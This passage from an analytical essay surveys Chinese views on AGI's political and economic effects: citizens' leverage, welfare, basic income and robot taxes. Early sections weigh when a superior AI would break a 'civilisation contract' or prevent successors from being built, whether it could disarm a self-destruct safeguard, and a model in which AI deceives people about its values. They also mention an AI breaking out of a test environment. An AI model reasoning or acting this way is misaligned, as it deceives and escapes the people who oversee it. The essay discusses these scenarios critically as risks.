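An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose workers demand a reform that would cost the government 15 units a year. If it refuses, they strike, which costs 40 units in lost output and 5 to suppress. Refusing costs 45 in total, so the government gives in. Now suppose machines do most of the work and much of the policing, so that a strike costs only 2 in lost output and 3 to suppress. Refusing now costs 5, so the government saves 10 by ignoring the workers, even if it is no crueller than before. AGI would reduce both costs far more than a machine that can do only one job.

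One objection is that many people have rights without being economically useful, such as pensioners and small children, and governments still spend a lot on them. This is partly because they have relatives who work, and in democracies pensioners also vote. If almost nobody worked, people would lose the protection of working relatives and have to rely on laws, elections and other people's decency.

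Countries that depend on oil revenue offer a rough comparison, because their governments need less from their citizens. Norway already had free elections and independent courts when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it remained a democracy. The Gulf monarchies used their oil money to pay for generous benefits and public jobs without giving up much power. The comparison suggests that AGI is less dangerous for citizens who have secured political rights before they lose their economic leverage, and that people without such rights might be comfortable as long as their rulers chose to be generous.

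### The civilisation contract

Zhang also considers what happens when machines become more capable than people, and proposes a "civilisation contract" between the two. Li and Wu, in *A Grand Global Collaboration*, similarly want people to treat AI as an emerging civilisation they will have to live with. Xia Yonghong of Beijing Normal University, in *人工智能伦理治理范式*, proposes "value symbiosis" between people and AI, based on mutual benefit and recognition.

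The stronger party might not keep its side of the bargain. People usually keep contracts because they want to do business again or because a court will punish them if they don't. But Zhang himself argues that people will have little left to offer, so the machines would lose little by ending the relationship. Hobbes thought agreements were only words unless force backed them up, and no court could enforce a judgment against a party more powerful than everyone else combined.

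A better reason for a powerful AI to treat people well is that it might expect people, or AI itself, to build something even more powerful. Treating people well helps establish a rule that the strong don't destroy the weak, and that rule could one day protect the AI.

This gives the machine a reason to keep the contract, but only under certain conditions. Suppose the machine would gain 10 units by breaking it and lose 100 if a successor destroyed it. Keeping the contract is the better choice if the machine thinks there is more than a 10% chance that its good behaviour will save it. Good behaviour can save it only if the successor knows how it behaved and cares. The successor might instead follow a different rule, such as protecting machines but not people. The first machine could also avoid the problem by preventing anyone from building a successor.

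The machine might also keep the contract because it cares about people or about keeping promises. This would be much more reliable, but then the machine's values would protect people and the contract would add little. Xia's principle of mutual recognition has the same weakness. It describes a good relationship between people and AI, but someone still has to build an AI that wants that relationship.

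A contract would be more useful if people made it before the machines became stronger. People could then still decide which systems to build, how much control to hand over and which powers to keep. These would be agreements among people about machines, and existing institutions could enforce some of them.

### Zhao Tingyang on human values and AI's gifts

If people's safety depends on a machine's values, the usual answer is to give it human ones. Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, thinks this "may very well be a suicidal mistake", in words quoted by Bertrand (2026), in *What’s left for us after AI?*

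Zhao explained why in a talk at Tsinghua University in June 2025. In the passage that nfultz (2026) reproduces in English, he calls human nature selfish, greedy and cruel, and notes that almost all religions tell people to restrain their desires. He argues that AI has no selfish genes, so it is closer than people are to the old Chinese ideal of a being that is good by nature, and that teaching it to imitate humans could make it dangerous. Feng blames capitalist society for teaching machines self-interest, but Zhao's argument would apply under any economic system.

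But an AI without selfish genes can still do harm, as the break-out from OpenAI's test environment showed. Language models also learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including the selfish and cruel parts, before anyone tries to align them, so skipping alignment wouldn't make them innocent.

Zhao also treats human nature and human values as nearly the same thing. But the religious rules that restrain greed are human values too, and an engineer could try to teach a machine the rules without the greed. The philosopher Xu Yingjin takes a more selective approach in *"人机对齐问题"对 DeepSeek 提出的哲学挑战*, an article on the challenge alignment poses for DeepSeek. Xu says that groups disagree about values, so an aligned system should preserve harmless cultural assumptions and filter out harmful prejudice. Xu defines a prejudice as an assumption that someone refuses to give up even when faced with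 clear counterexamples.

That definition works better for factual beliefs than for political ones, because a counterexample can show that a stereotype is wrong but can't settle how much power a government should have. Someone still has to choose the values, and a machine that has learned a ruler's values perfectly could be more dangerous to citizens than one that hasn't learned anyone's values.

In the abstract of *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?*, Zhao argues that the danger lies in AI's self-consciousness rather than its abilities. The threat would come from a system that could reflect on its own rules, write new ones and perhaps invent a language as powerful as a human one. Ding's *The Bostrom of China?* summarises an earlier essay in which Zhao proposed safeguards. One was a kind of bomb inside an AI system that would destroy the system if it tried to change its own programming.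 Another was almost unlimited energy, so that people and superintelligence wouldn't have to compete for it.

Taken literally, the bomb would rule out recursive self-improvement. It would work only if a superintelligence couldn't disarm it, and a system capable of rewriting itself might be able to disarm the bomb first.

Zhao says people can fight AI's bad effects, but warns that "humanity may die of all the good things AI creates". Citizens might lose self-government in this way without anyone seizing power. For example, a town council might ask an AI for advice on its budget and get a better one, then ask about schools and roads the next year. After twenty years, the councillors might approve whatever the system recommends, with nobody in the town remembering how to draw up a budget. The residents could still vote to turn the system off, but they never would because their lives would become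 much worse.

Depending on others in this way doesn't always make people less free. Most people can't check their doctor's reasoning, but they can find another doctor, complain to a regulator or sue. The council would be safer if it could compare several independent systems and if some of its staff could still do the work. But if an AGI surpassed people at nearly everything, keeping these safeguards would mean accepting a worse result whenever a person made the decision.

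### People who become like machines

Bertrand quotes Liu Yongmou, the philosopher who complained that promoters oversell AGI, as saying that people becoming like machines is a bigger problem than machines becoming human.

Bertrand traces this concern to a story in the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic more than two thousand years old. An old gardener waters his vegetables with a jar. A visitor tells him about a labour-saving device, but he refuses to use it, saying that people who use machines develop a "machine-heart" (机心), a mind that schemes and calculates. The food-delivery riders whose apps pushed them to break traffic laws are a modern version of the story, because delivery deadlines governed how they used their minds.

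Chen Yun sees something similar outside work, where algorithms tell people what to buy, eat and aim for, and have become adults' "electronic parents". In *逆向价值对齐困境下人工智能治理范式重构* (2026), Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue of Southeast University suggest that AI may start to pass its values to people, in three stages. AI first deceives people about its values, then people hand over authority to it, and finally its values colonise theirs. Democracy would be of little help by the final stage, because voters would sincerely want what AI had taught them to want.

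It would be hard to tell when this had happened, since people have always learned values from books, priests and television. One warning sign might be that people's opinions converge on those of whichever AI they use, and change when the company updates it. If people had found better arguments, their views wouldn't change with each update.

Writers in China can discuss this danger openly, at least as it affects education. On 24 July 2026 the overseas edition of *People's Daily* printed a column by Wang Meihua asking what people lose if they outsource thinking to AI. Wang compared getting answers without effort to eating bread that someone else has chewed. The column was about learning and creativity. It would be much riskier for the Party's newspaper to discuss how a public that has stopped thinking critically is also easier to govern.

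### Accelerationism, seen from Hong Kong

Several Chinese legal scholars discussed the political question at a forum on the philosophy of AI regulation, held at the University of Hong Kong in October 2025. The Chinese University of Hong Kong (2026) published three of the talks in the June issue of its journal *Twenty-First Century*.

Ji Weidong of Shanghai Jiao Tong University spoke about accelerationism, the belief that people should speed up technology and capitalism instead of restraining them. Ji traces it from the British philosopher Nick Land, who wanted to push existing institutions until they collapsed, to the American programmer Curtis Yarvin. Yarvin proposed running a country like a company, under a chief executive. Residents couldn't vote, but they could leave if they disliked the result. Ji calls this combination of personal freedom and absolute rule a paradox.

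Supporters of a newer branch, "effective accelerationism", want to reach AGI as fast as possible. Ji argues that these ideas entered the White House in January 2025. Ji's evidence includes attempts to stop American states from regulating AI, and the Department of Government Efficiency, which cut the American civil service the way Elon Musk had cut Twitter. Ji asks whether this alliance of technology bosses and government is a new "Washington Consensus", a term for the free-market policies that American institutions once urged on poorer countries.

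Some of the connections Ji draws are loose. A politician can oppose regulation because companies lobbied against it, without having read any philosophy. Ji also acknowledges in a footnote that American agencies began to intervene in April 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model proved good at finding software flaws. This suggests that the government isn't committed to acceleration regardless of the risks.

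Ji's criticism is aimed at the United States, but the complaint that Yarvin's company-state replaces consent with efficiency could apply to any government that citizens can't vote out, including China's. Yarvin and Land admired Hong Kong, Singapore and Dubai for combining efficiency with authoritarian rule. Land moved to Shanghai, and Ji suggests that he saw the triumph of accelerationism in the city's skyscrapers, smart-city projects and World AI Conference. Ji doesn't ask whether Land was right about China.

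The other two speakers discussed narrower protections. Sun Xiaoxia of Zhejiang University argued that "risk anxiety" shouldn't dominate China's future AI law. Sun thinks many dangers arise when a system that is good at acting but poor at judging is given a task that needs judgement. A court ruling, for example, needs much more judgement than a film recommendation. Sun therefore argues that the law should put human judgement ahead of efficiency in courts and schools, and require audits and fair procedures in public administration. Sun also wants the state to use its regulatory powers proportionately.

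These rules would help citizens treated unfairly by a bad algorithm, though they would help less against a good one. AGI with excellent judgement would close the gap that worries Sun Xiaoxia, but it would also make an oppressive government more effective by reducing its mistakes about whom to watch.

Sun Haochen, of the University of Hong Kong, proposed a public right to know what AI has made. Technology companies would have to label AI output, and people who claimed copyright in work made with AI would have to explain what they had changed. Labels could protect public debate from fake videos and machine-written opinion if they were hard to remove. But a labelled speech can still mislead voters, and a label doesn't give people the power to refuse an order written by a machine.

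### Xu Chenggang on totalitarian rule

Xu Chenggang, the economist who doubts that AI can plan an economy, argues in writing abroad that AI strengthens totalitarian rule, in which a party tries to control every part of society. The Hong Kong speakers avoided this argument, and censorship makes it very hard to publish inside China. Xu's economic criticism was easier to print. Soon after the government's 2017 AI plan, Xu wrote in an article for the Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business in Beijing that planners could only follow where others had led.

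Xu's distinction between hard and soft data helps to explain why AI can help a government to control people even if it can't help it to run the economy. Planners need both kinds, and soft data is difficult to record, but police can do a lot with hard data such as faces, phone locations, messages and payments. Police also have a simpler goal, since they can prevent a protest just by finding the organisers, whereas planners have to satisfy millions of different wishes.

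AGI could also end dictators' dependence on other people. They have long needed people to read intercepted letters, guard prisons and fire on crowds, and these people sometimes refuse. East Germany's secret police had a vast network of informers, but the authorities in Leipzig held back when tens of thousands of people marched in 1989. If machines did all of this work, a ruler would no longer have to worry about the loyalty of guards and clerks.

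A dictator who replaced the army with a very capable AI would have to worry about the AI instead of the soldiers. Zeng Yi and Andrew Yao doubt that anyone can be sure of controlling such a system, and the dictator would have nobody to call on if it disobeyed. Citizens would be in danger whether the dictator or the AI won.

### Facial recognition and protest

The best evidence on whether AI helps the Chinese state control people comes from facial recognition, a much less capable technology than AGI. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied local governments' purchases of facial-recognition software. They combined records of almost 3 million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 with 9,267 episodes of unrest from a database of news reports covering 2014 to 2020.

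They first found that unrest led local governments to buy significantly more facial-recognition AI in the following quarter, along with the high-resolution cameras it needs.

Testing whether the technology reduces unrest was harder. Governments buy it where they expect trouble, so simply comparing places with and without it could make it look useless or even harmful. The researchers instead used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest and which local officials can't control. If the technology works, fine weather should increase protest less in cities that have already bought a lot of facial-recognition AI than in cities that haven't. The researchers found this pattern across China.

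They also found that the companies that won the contracts produced about 49% more software products in the two years afterwards than before. Some of the extra products were for commercial customers, and the companies became more likely to export. This suggests a loop in which unrest leads to police contracts, the contracts help AI companies grow, and the companies' products make further unrest less likely.

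The result partly challenges Xu's claim that the state can only follow. Government demand did lead to more innovation, at least as measured by new software. But buying a product is different from planning an industry, and a count of software products doesn't show how many were original.

The findings on protest also have limits. News reports miss many Chinese protests, especially when censors are active, and some people may have moved their complaints online instead of giving up. The weather method shows that existing cameras weakened the link between good weather and unrest, which is indirect evidence that the cameras prevented protests but doesn't show that they kept the Party in power.

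Extending the results to AGI would require much larger assumptions. Facial recognition can identify someone in a crowd, but a police officer still has to decide what to do and do it. The study therefore supports the claim that AI can make repression easier, but it doesn't examine what happens when a government no longer needs the officer. It also doesn't test Zhang's argument, because the protesters lived in an economy that still depended on their work. AGI could make protests easier to suppress, but it could also give far more people a reason to protest by putting them out of work.

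## What commentators expect AGI to do to jobs

Chinese commentators on AI and work range from a DeepSeek researcher who thinks machines could take over nearly all of it to officials who expect AI to help graduates find jobs. The most developed argument comes from Cai Fang, a labour economist and former vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a vice-ministerial post. He thinks AGI could replace almost every occupation, and wants China to build a universal welfare state before that happens.

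### Why Cai Fang thinks this wave is different

Cai's *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?* (July 2024) gives three reasons why AI differs from earlier automation, the first of which is its breadth. Weavers replaced by the power loom could look for work that looms couldn't do, but Cai expects AGI to spare no job, "simple, complex, physical, or intellectual".

The second is speed, which Cai thinks will leave workers less time to adjust. Cai counts 180 years from the Mechanical Turk, a fake chess-playing machine of 1770, to Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence. It took another 47 years for a computer to beat the world chess champion and about 20 more for AlphaGo to win at Go, but only one year separated ChatGPT from Sora, OpenAI's video generator. These gaps don't measure much, because the Mechanical Turk was a hoax and ChatGPT and Sora do different things. But Cai is probably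 right about workers, because software spreads much faster than steam engines did.

The third is competition among governments and companies, which believe that leading in AI is a matter of life and death and so won't slow down to protect jobs. Large models are also expensive to build and run, and developers can recover the money by helping customers produce more with fewer people. Cai concludes that large job losses are almost inevitable.

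But higher productivity destroys jobs only if customers don't buy enough of the extra output. Suppose ten accountants serve 100 clients and AI lets each handle twice as many. If lower fees attract another 100 clients, the firm still needs all ten, but if they attract only 40, it needs seven. *引领人工智能创造更多更高质量就业* (2025), Cai's own paper on steering AI towards more and better jobs, makes the related argument that cutting labour isn't the only way to raise productivity, and that policy should discourage developers from making replacing workers their aim.

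### Five kinds of work for displaced people

Cai's 2024 article lists five kinds of work that displaced workers can move into and names most of them after economists or politicians. Only the performers and the unpublished writer in the table are his own examples.

| Kind of work | Cai's label | Example | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| More skilled jobs | "Mnuchin-style", after an optimistic former US treasury secretary | A bookkeeper learns to audit AI systems | The people who get these jobs usually aren't the ones who lost the old jobs |
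| Less productive, worse-paid jobs | "Reverse Kuznets" | A programmer becomes a ride-hailing driver | The work is less secure and less respected |
| Services in high demand that are hard to make more productive | "Baumol's cost disease" | Actors and musicians | Demand for them isn't unlimited |
| Jobs that come from new kinds of consumption | "Say's law" | A shop assistant starts selling clothes by livestream | Nobody knows in advance what these jobs will be |
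| Activities that society starts to count as work | "Keynesian" | A writer who has never sold a book receives public money | Society has to be able to afford it |

Simon Kuznets thought that workers normally move to more productive industries as an economy develops, so a programmer who becomes a driver is moving in the opposite direction. William Baumol observed that a string quartet needs as many players as it did in Mozart's day. Cai's fifth category also includes people who stop looking for work and live on their parents' money or a basic income, which is a very broad use of the word "job".

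AGI would threaten the first and fourth kinds because it could learn new skills and occupations too. It would also compete for the badly paid jobs once robots were cheap enough. Performers would be safer if audiences still wanted to watch people. Only the fifth kind doesn't require a customer or employer to prefer a person to a machine, but somebody has to pay for it.

### Before and after AGI

Cai developed the argument in a book on AI and China's labour market. Its translated introduction, *Cai Fang* (2026), divides automation into two phases.

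In the first phase, AI destroys jobs that need less skill and creates jobs that need more. In effect, more skilled people replace less skilled ones, although machines seem to be doing the replacing. This widens pay gaps and causes structural unemployment, which is joblessness that lasts because workers' skills don't match the jobs on offer. In the second phase, AI matches or surpasses human intelligence and tends to replace everyone, so being better trained than other people no longer protects a worker. Cai thinks the first phase is well under way and that early signs of the second are appearing.

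He gives no date for the second phase, but Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, suggested one in November 2025 at the World Internet Conference, a government-organised event in Wuzhen. According to RTHK's *DeepSeek rep warns of huge job losses as AI improves* (2025), Chen expected AI to be a great help in the short term, to threaten jobs within 5 to 10 years as it took over some human work, and perhaps to take over the rest within 10 to 20 years (2035 to 2045). In a longer quotation translated by Stephen G., Chen said that replacing most human jobs could be the mark of the AI revolution's success.

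Chen said he was very positive about the technology but negative about its effect on society. He wanted technology companies to act as a "defender" and warn the public about which jobs would disappear first. A warning would help people choose careers, but it wouldn't replace lost income, and his company is trying to build the technology he was warning about. Like the founders' forecasts, his dates are well-informed guesses and don't come from a published model.

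Cai thinks that education and social protection will still be the right tools after AGI arrives. But he also says that skills will no longer protect jobs in that phase, so it is hard to see how education could. In 2024 he hoped that people would keep an advantage in empathy, emotional intelligence and tacit knowledge (things people know but can't easily explain). Zhang Dandan, an economist at Peking University, however, says in *How Will Artificial Intelligence Affect Our Work?* (2025) that language models also perform well on emotional intelligence. Zhang finds that demand for communication and learning skills is falling fastest, and sees rising demand for professional expertise, management and problem-solving.

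Cai also wants compulsory education to start at three or four, when he thinks children learn social and emotional skills best. This may be a good policy anyway, but a child who starts school at three in 2027 will be 22 in 2046, after the last date in Chen's forecast.

By June 2026 Cai sounded more moderate. In *Cai Fang's prescription for AI job disruption in China*, a translation of a front-page article in *Study Times*, Cai (2026) still expects AI to progress towards AGI and spread from average to the most expert office work, and AI-equipped robots to displace manual workers on a large scale. But he calls the problem "structural", as he had in an interview with the Chinese news site ce.cn, excerpts of which China Daily published four days earlier. In that interview, Cai (2026) described employers who can't fill good jobs and job seekers who lack the right skills. Training can fix this kind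 of mismatch, but it couldn't fix the second phase he describes in his book.

The *Study Times* article also explains why job losses might outpace job creation even if AI is equally good at replacing workers and creating jobs. An employer who replaces a clerk saves a salary immediately, while the benefits of inventing a new kind of job arrive later and go mostly to other people. Cai therefore wants the state to reward companies in advance for creating jobs. One approach he favours is combining robots with augmented reality, which adds information to what a worker sees, so that less skilled people could do a wider range of tasks.

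### Who gains

Nie Huihua, an economist at Renmin University, thinks AI benefits business owners and not workers. Huang Yiping, who heads Peking University's National School of Development, cites Samsung's unmanned factories as a reason to fear that workers may be unable to earn a stable income. Fu reports both views.

Research on Chinese companies partly supports these commentators. He Xiaogang and Mao Xinya (2025), in *人工智能、企业市场势力与劳动收入份额*, find that AI increases companies' market power, which gives them more control over how income is divided and reduces labour's share. The effect is larger in concentrated markets and where protection for workers is weak.

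Liu Dongsheng and Yuan Yuan (2026) find in *人工智能、技能剥离与企业收入差距* that AI narrows the pay gap between ordinary employees and managers, because it raises ordinary employees' average pay and has little effect on managers' pay. They matched online job advertisements with the annual reports of companies listed in mainland China and found that AI increased the demand for complex problem-solving among ordinary staff.

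These findings are compatible. If a company's income rises from 100 to 150 and its wage bill from 60 to 75, the same employees earn 25% more on average while labour's share falls from 60% to 50%. In that case, Nie's claim is too strong for people who keep their jobs, though the owners still gain more. It may be right about people who lose their jobs or never get hired, since average pay inside companies doesn't include them. Neither study covers what would happen if the company didn't need employees.

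### The case for optimism

Optimists can point to China's record. In 1978 about 70% of Chinese workers were in agriculture, and by 2024, according to official figures in ChinaTalk, only 22.2% were. Hundreds of millions of people changed how they made a living, and most became much richer. State companies also laid off tens of millions of workers around the turn of the century, and the economy then grew faster.

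This is good evidence that China can cope with enormous changes in employment. But the farmers moved to factories, building sites and shops that needed them, and many older workers from state companies never found comparable jobs. Cai's warning that new jobs often go to people other than those who lost the old ones applies to China's successes too.

Some officials and state media go further and deny that AI is a replacement for people at all. In a *People's Daily* commentary, which China Daily (2025) published in English, Zhi Chunli argues that AI writes poems by calculating probabilities, without a human poet's feelings, and is therefore a tool that can't replace people's empathy or ethical judgement. This argument has the same weakness as Wang Weiguang's about machine thought, because a company can still use an advertising slogan written by a machine without feelings.

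Geopolitechs' *China will release policy document on responding to the impact of AI* reports that experts linked to the human resources ministry think new jobs could match or outnumber the lost ones, and that AI may bring them sooner by helping new industries grow faster. According to iChongqing, the ministry has recognised 72 new occupations in five years, including more than 20 tied to AI, and expects each to employ 300,000 to 500,000 people in its early stages. iChongqing gives the example of Zhang Chao, a former car-leasing manager who now works as a remote safety operator for robotaxis in Beijing.

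Twenty occupations of that size would employ 6 to 10 million people. China expected 12.7 million university graduates in 2026, so in their early stages the AI occupations wouldn't employ one year's graduates. The figures also don't subtract the jobs that AI removes. If one remote operator can supervise three robotaxis, a driver has at best a one in three chance of getting the new job.

Older evidence from companies is more encouraging. In *人工智能应用与企业就业吸纳*, Peng Shuhong (2024) analysed listed companies' annual reports and found that those using more AI employed more people, because they became more productive and expanded. This happened only when lower prices attracted many more customers and the company's AI was good enough and suited its business. Competitors that didn't use AI employed fewer people, so some of the new jobs may have moved from one company to another.

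The optimists' theory also depends on whether AI can learn new tasks by itself. Many economists treat production as a set of tasks divided between people and machines. Automation takes tasks away from people, but new tasks appear that people do better, so employment can recover. Bai Junfei, Zhu Qiubo and Luo Li (2026), in *人工智能的自学习能力、就业冲击与法定工作时间*, added self-learning machines to a model of this kind and got a worse outlook for jobs and inequality. This makes sense, because a machine that can teach itself new tasks shortens the time when only people can do them.

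Change may be slower because tasks depend on each other. A policy note from ShanghaiTech University, *AI 对经济的影响、制度设计和经济学范式改变* (2026), summarises a model by the Stanford economist Charles Jones in which the tasks that AI can't do hold back the whole economy. If a share *s* of spending goes on tasks that AI makes unlimited and free, output rises to at most 1/(1 − *s*) times its old level. Automating all knowledge work, about a third of the American economy, would therefore raise output by at most half. People who do the remaining tasks could become more valuable. But this limit protects workers only while some tasks need people, and AGI with good robots might leave very few such tasks.

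### Would a shrinking population solve the problem?

People worried about China's economy are most drawn to the argument that the country will soon be short of workers anyway. The number of people aged 16 to 59 has been falling since 2012 and was 851 million in 2025, according to People's Daily (2026). China had about 2.9 people of working age for every child or elderly person in 2010, but only about 2.2 by 2024.

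Huang Yiping worries about unmanned factories but thinks AI could soften the effect of the labour shortage, an opportunity Japan didn't have when its population aged. Ji Mo, an economist at the bank DBS, expects AI to offset part of the cost of ageing. A visitor to Chinese technology companies writes in jasmi.news' *notes on AI, labor, and China* that people there suggested fully automated factories as a way to keep the economy growing while birth rates fall.

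Using AI to offset a shrinking workforce works well if machines replace the people who retire, but much less well if AI replaces young office workers first. A hypothetical town has 100 filled jobs, 60 physical and 40 at desks. Over ten years, 12 physical workers and three office workers retire, and ten young people start work, eight of them trained for office jobs. The workforce falls to 95. AI then removes five desk jobs, so the number of jobs also falls to 95, but the town has 45 office workers and only 35 desk jobs.

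| | Workers | Jobs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical work | 50 | 60 | 10 vacancies |
| Office work | 45 | 35 | 10 people without work |
| Total | 95 | 95 | The numbers match, but the people don't |

Without AI, the town would have had the same ten vacancies but only five surplus office workers. AI has therefore doubled unemployment without filling any vacancies, even though the workforce and the number of jobs shrank by the same amount.

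Automation currently seems to be affecting office work before manual work. Zhang Dandan ranks accountants, editors and programmers among the workers most exposed to language models, and cleaners, porters and restaurant cooks among the least. In Caixin's *AI Is Freezing Entry-Level Hiring More Than Cutting Jobs* (2026), Zhang says that employers are mostly hiring fewer junior staff rather than laying off existing staff. Liang Wenfeng expects useful robots to arrive last. ChinaTalk estimates that about 72% of Chinese workers do jobs that require their physical presence, compared with 47% in the United States, so most Chinese workers, unlike graduates, may be safe for a while.

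In *Three Warnings from the U.S. AI Dilemma* (2026), Shen Yan, another Peking University economist, argues that in the United States junior office jobs are disappearing first, and that a generation could lose the normal start to its career. If companies stop hiring trainee accountants, they may also run short of experienced ones later, unless AI has replaced those too.

Stephen G., by contrast, thinks low-wage workers in China could be the most vulnerable, because robots already serve food and deliver items in hotels, and robotaxis and drones threaten the jobs of many of the country's 200 million gig workers. Automating low-wage jobs would ease a labour shortage more than automating better-paid ones, but it would hurt people with smaller savings and weaker insurance.

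The mismatch might also shrink over time. If wages for nurses, carers and electricians rise, more young people will train for these jobs. But families who have spent years paying for an education meant to lead to an office job won't change their plans quickly, and wages in elderly care will rise only if somebody can afford to pay them.

The demographic argument better explains how China could support its old people, because machines can produce goods for pensioners even if graduates are unemployed, though the government would still have to collect some of the machines' output. The argument also fails if Chen Deli is right that AI could take over all human work within 20 years, because a workforce that shrinks by 1% a year would be only about 18% smaller by then.

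Huang Yiping warned that companies "can't just make everyone lose their jobs overnight", because this would cause public outrage. Futu's *Huang Yiping discusses the replacement of labor with ai* reports that he considers both companies and governments responsible for a smooth transition.

### Permanent posts and endless tea

Office workers in government and state companies may be hard to replace whatever AI can do. Early in 2026 the investor Bob Chen, who used to research the economy for the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, parodied a report by the investment research firm Citrini about a "global intelligence crisis" in 2028. In Chen's version, algorithms hardly disturb these "pseudo white-collar" workers, who meet in antique conference rooms where somebody tops up the tea every ten minutes and nobody records anything in a form that AI could read.

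Chen told ChinaTalk that there is truth in the joke. China's public sector runs on *bianzhi* (编制), a quota of permanent, government-funded posts with almost complete job security. Unlike a private company, a county government that keeps unnecessary clerks doesn't risk losing customers to a cheaper rival.

Much of officials' work is harder to replace than it looks. Local officials visit residents and win support for policies, while more senior ones manage relations between agencies. For security reasons, offices still keep many records on paper, CDs and even floppy disks. The Party also needs people it trusts in every district.

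The Youth League team that used DeepSeek for most of its speeches shows that AI can take over much of an official's paperwork without eliminating the official's post. Even an AGI that could do every task might leave the posts in place, because the state has its own reasons for employing people. Those reasons would no longer protect the posts if leaders decided they trusted the machine more than officials.

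The protection has limits. ChinaTalk cites estimates that about 50 million people, only about 6% of the working-age population, are on some kind of government payroll. Employees at many state companies have similar security but don't hold *bianzhi* posts, and executives there expect AI to cause major restructuring, according to Gulf Times' *China pins hopes on society-wide AI push to add jobs*.

The system also protects people who already have posts better than graduates who want one. Helen Qiao, an economist at Bank of America, thinks state companies will reduce the harm to new graduates. Stephen G. doubts that public employment can do this on a large scale, because local governments are deep in debt. Posts that are safe from AI may still not pay a full salary. In some places, officials were once promised at least six months' wages a year, with a goal of eight. They are now promised at least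 three, with a goal of six.

### Cai Fang's welfare state and Xi's objection

If most people eventually can't earn a living, someone else has to support them. Cai called in 2024 for a "Chinese-style welfare state" that would cover everyone. Existing schemes try to separate people who deserve help from people who are "lying flat" (躺平), Chinese slang for doing as little as possible. Cai thinks this will become impossible as jobs disappear faster. If a translator loses their job to AI and then spends a year at home, an official can't easily tell whether they have given up or there is no work.

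His 2026 article turns this into specific reforms:

- The minimum living allowance, a payment for the poorest households, should be larger and reach more people.
- The minimum wage should gradually approach a living wage.
- The basic pension for people outside the main workplace scheme should become an equal, unconditional payment to all old people, whether or not they have paid contributions.

Cai also wants to reform *hukou* (户口), the household registration system that ties access to many public services to a registered place of residence. Migrants often leave their children behind because the children can't easily go to school where their parents work. Cai considers this barrier the most urgent to remove, because parents' care helps children develop the social skills that he hopes AI won't match. Reform would also make it easier for families to move when jobs move. But cities would have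 to pay for more schools, clinics and benefits, and many are short of money.

Xi opposes what he calls "welfarism" (福利主义), meaning benefits so generous that they encourage idleness. His objection is partly valid in Cai's first phase. In the town with ten vacancies, a comfortable allowance might make an unemployed graduate less willing to train as a carer. The objection is much weaker after AGI, because people can't take jobs that don't exist, even to escape poverty.

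The unconditional pension is the easiest part of Cai's plan to defend against Xi, since few people expect an 80-year-old to look for work. It could also encourage younger adults to spend more, because they would need to save less for old age. Cai has become more careful about the pace. In 2024 he wanted the welfare system to improve at the speed of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In *Study Times* he asked for gradual change "within appropriate limits".

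### Basic income

Cai cites universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone, as a reference point for these reforms. Alicia Garcia-Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, goes further, arguing that Chinese people won't be able to cope with falling wages and youth unemployment without some kind of basic income, as Gulf Today's *China hopes AI deployment will boost productivity* (2026) reports.

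Even a modest basic income of 1,000 yuan a month for each of China's 1.4 billion people would cost 16.8 trillion yuan a year, about 12% of GDP in 2025. Paying the same amount only to the roughly 300 million people aged 60 or over would cost 3.6 trillion yuan, or about 2.6% of GDP, before subtracting the pensions they already receive. Basic income would be easier to afford if AGI made the economy several times larger, but people may need the money before that happens.

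The ShanghaiTech note repeats two objections to a basic income from Geoffrey Hinton. Replacing workers would shrink tax revenue from wages, and money can't give people the dignity they get from useful work. The lost revenue is less serious for China's general budget, which relies heavily on taxes on consumption and companies, but it is a problem for social insurance, which depends on payroll contributions. The loss of dignity is a reason to help people find something worthwhile to do, but people who lose their jobs will also face it without a basic income, and they will have less money.

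Bai and colleagues would rather share out the remaining work by cutting statutory working hours in planned steps. If AI reduced the total work by a fifth, cutting the working week from 40 hours to 32 could keep the same number of people employed. Their weekly pay would also fall by a fifth unless hourly wages rose. This is a sensible response to a partial loss of work, but it would do little if employers needed hardly anyone.

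Liu Qingfeng, head of the speech-technology company iFlytek, has proposed special unemployment insurance for people displaced by AI, and a grace period of 6 to 12 months before layoffs. Insurance works when most people pay in and only a few claim, so Liu's scheme would suit Cai's first phase but run out of money in the second.

### Should robots pay tax?

Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree, said in August 2025 that he would support taxing what robots produce. His example was a company that gets permission to send robots to farm wasteland and gives the state a share of the crop. Manufacturers rarely suggest taxing their own customers. But his example leaves out the harder case of robots replacing workers, because nobody was farming the wasteland.

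Cai Lei, a former vice-president of JD.com, opposes a robot tax, arguing that it would take resources from the companies adopting robots fastest and that China's priority should be to win the international competition for technological leadership. This objection is serious for an exporter, because if a Chinese factory pays the tax and a Vietnamese one doesn't, some orders will go to Vietnam.

The damage depends on the size of the tax. If a robot saves a factory 80,000 yuan a year, the factory still has good reason to buy it with a tax of 10,000 yuan, but not with a tax of 90,000. A high tax could protect some jobs but would raise little money, because companies would buy fewer robots. Lü Guoquan, chief of staff of the state-run trade union federation, has pointed to foreign practices that China could adopt, including extra taxes of 0.5% to 3% to fund unemployment benefits and a rule that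 companies spend part of their savings from automation on training.

Officials would also have to decide what counts as a robot. A mechanical arm is easy to count, but one AI program can do the work of a thousand clerks or help one clerk write faster. Taxing profits would avoid this problem, though companies can often move profits abroad.

Another option is to lower the payroll contributions that make workers artificially expensive. Chinese employers pay about 16% of a worker's wage into pensions, 6% into medical insurance and 5% to 12% into a housing fund. An employer therefore pays at least 2,700 yuan on top of a monthly wage of 10,000 yuan, but pays no contributions for a robot. The ShanghaiTech note, following the economist Daron Acemoglu, recommends taxing labour and machines equally. If China lowered payroll contributions and raised taxes on company profits or capital, it could reduce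 the incentive to replace people without defining what counts as a robot. Companies that use many machines and few workers would still pay more overall, so Cai Lei's objection would remain.

Cai Lei treats international competition as a reason not to tax automation, while Cai Fang's third reason for expecting large job losses was that competition would stop anyone from slowing down. If both are right, the country most determined to win that competition will most need a welfare system but be least willing to fund it by taxing those who profit from automation.

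## Is AGI near, and does Beijing act as if it were?

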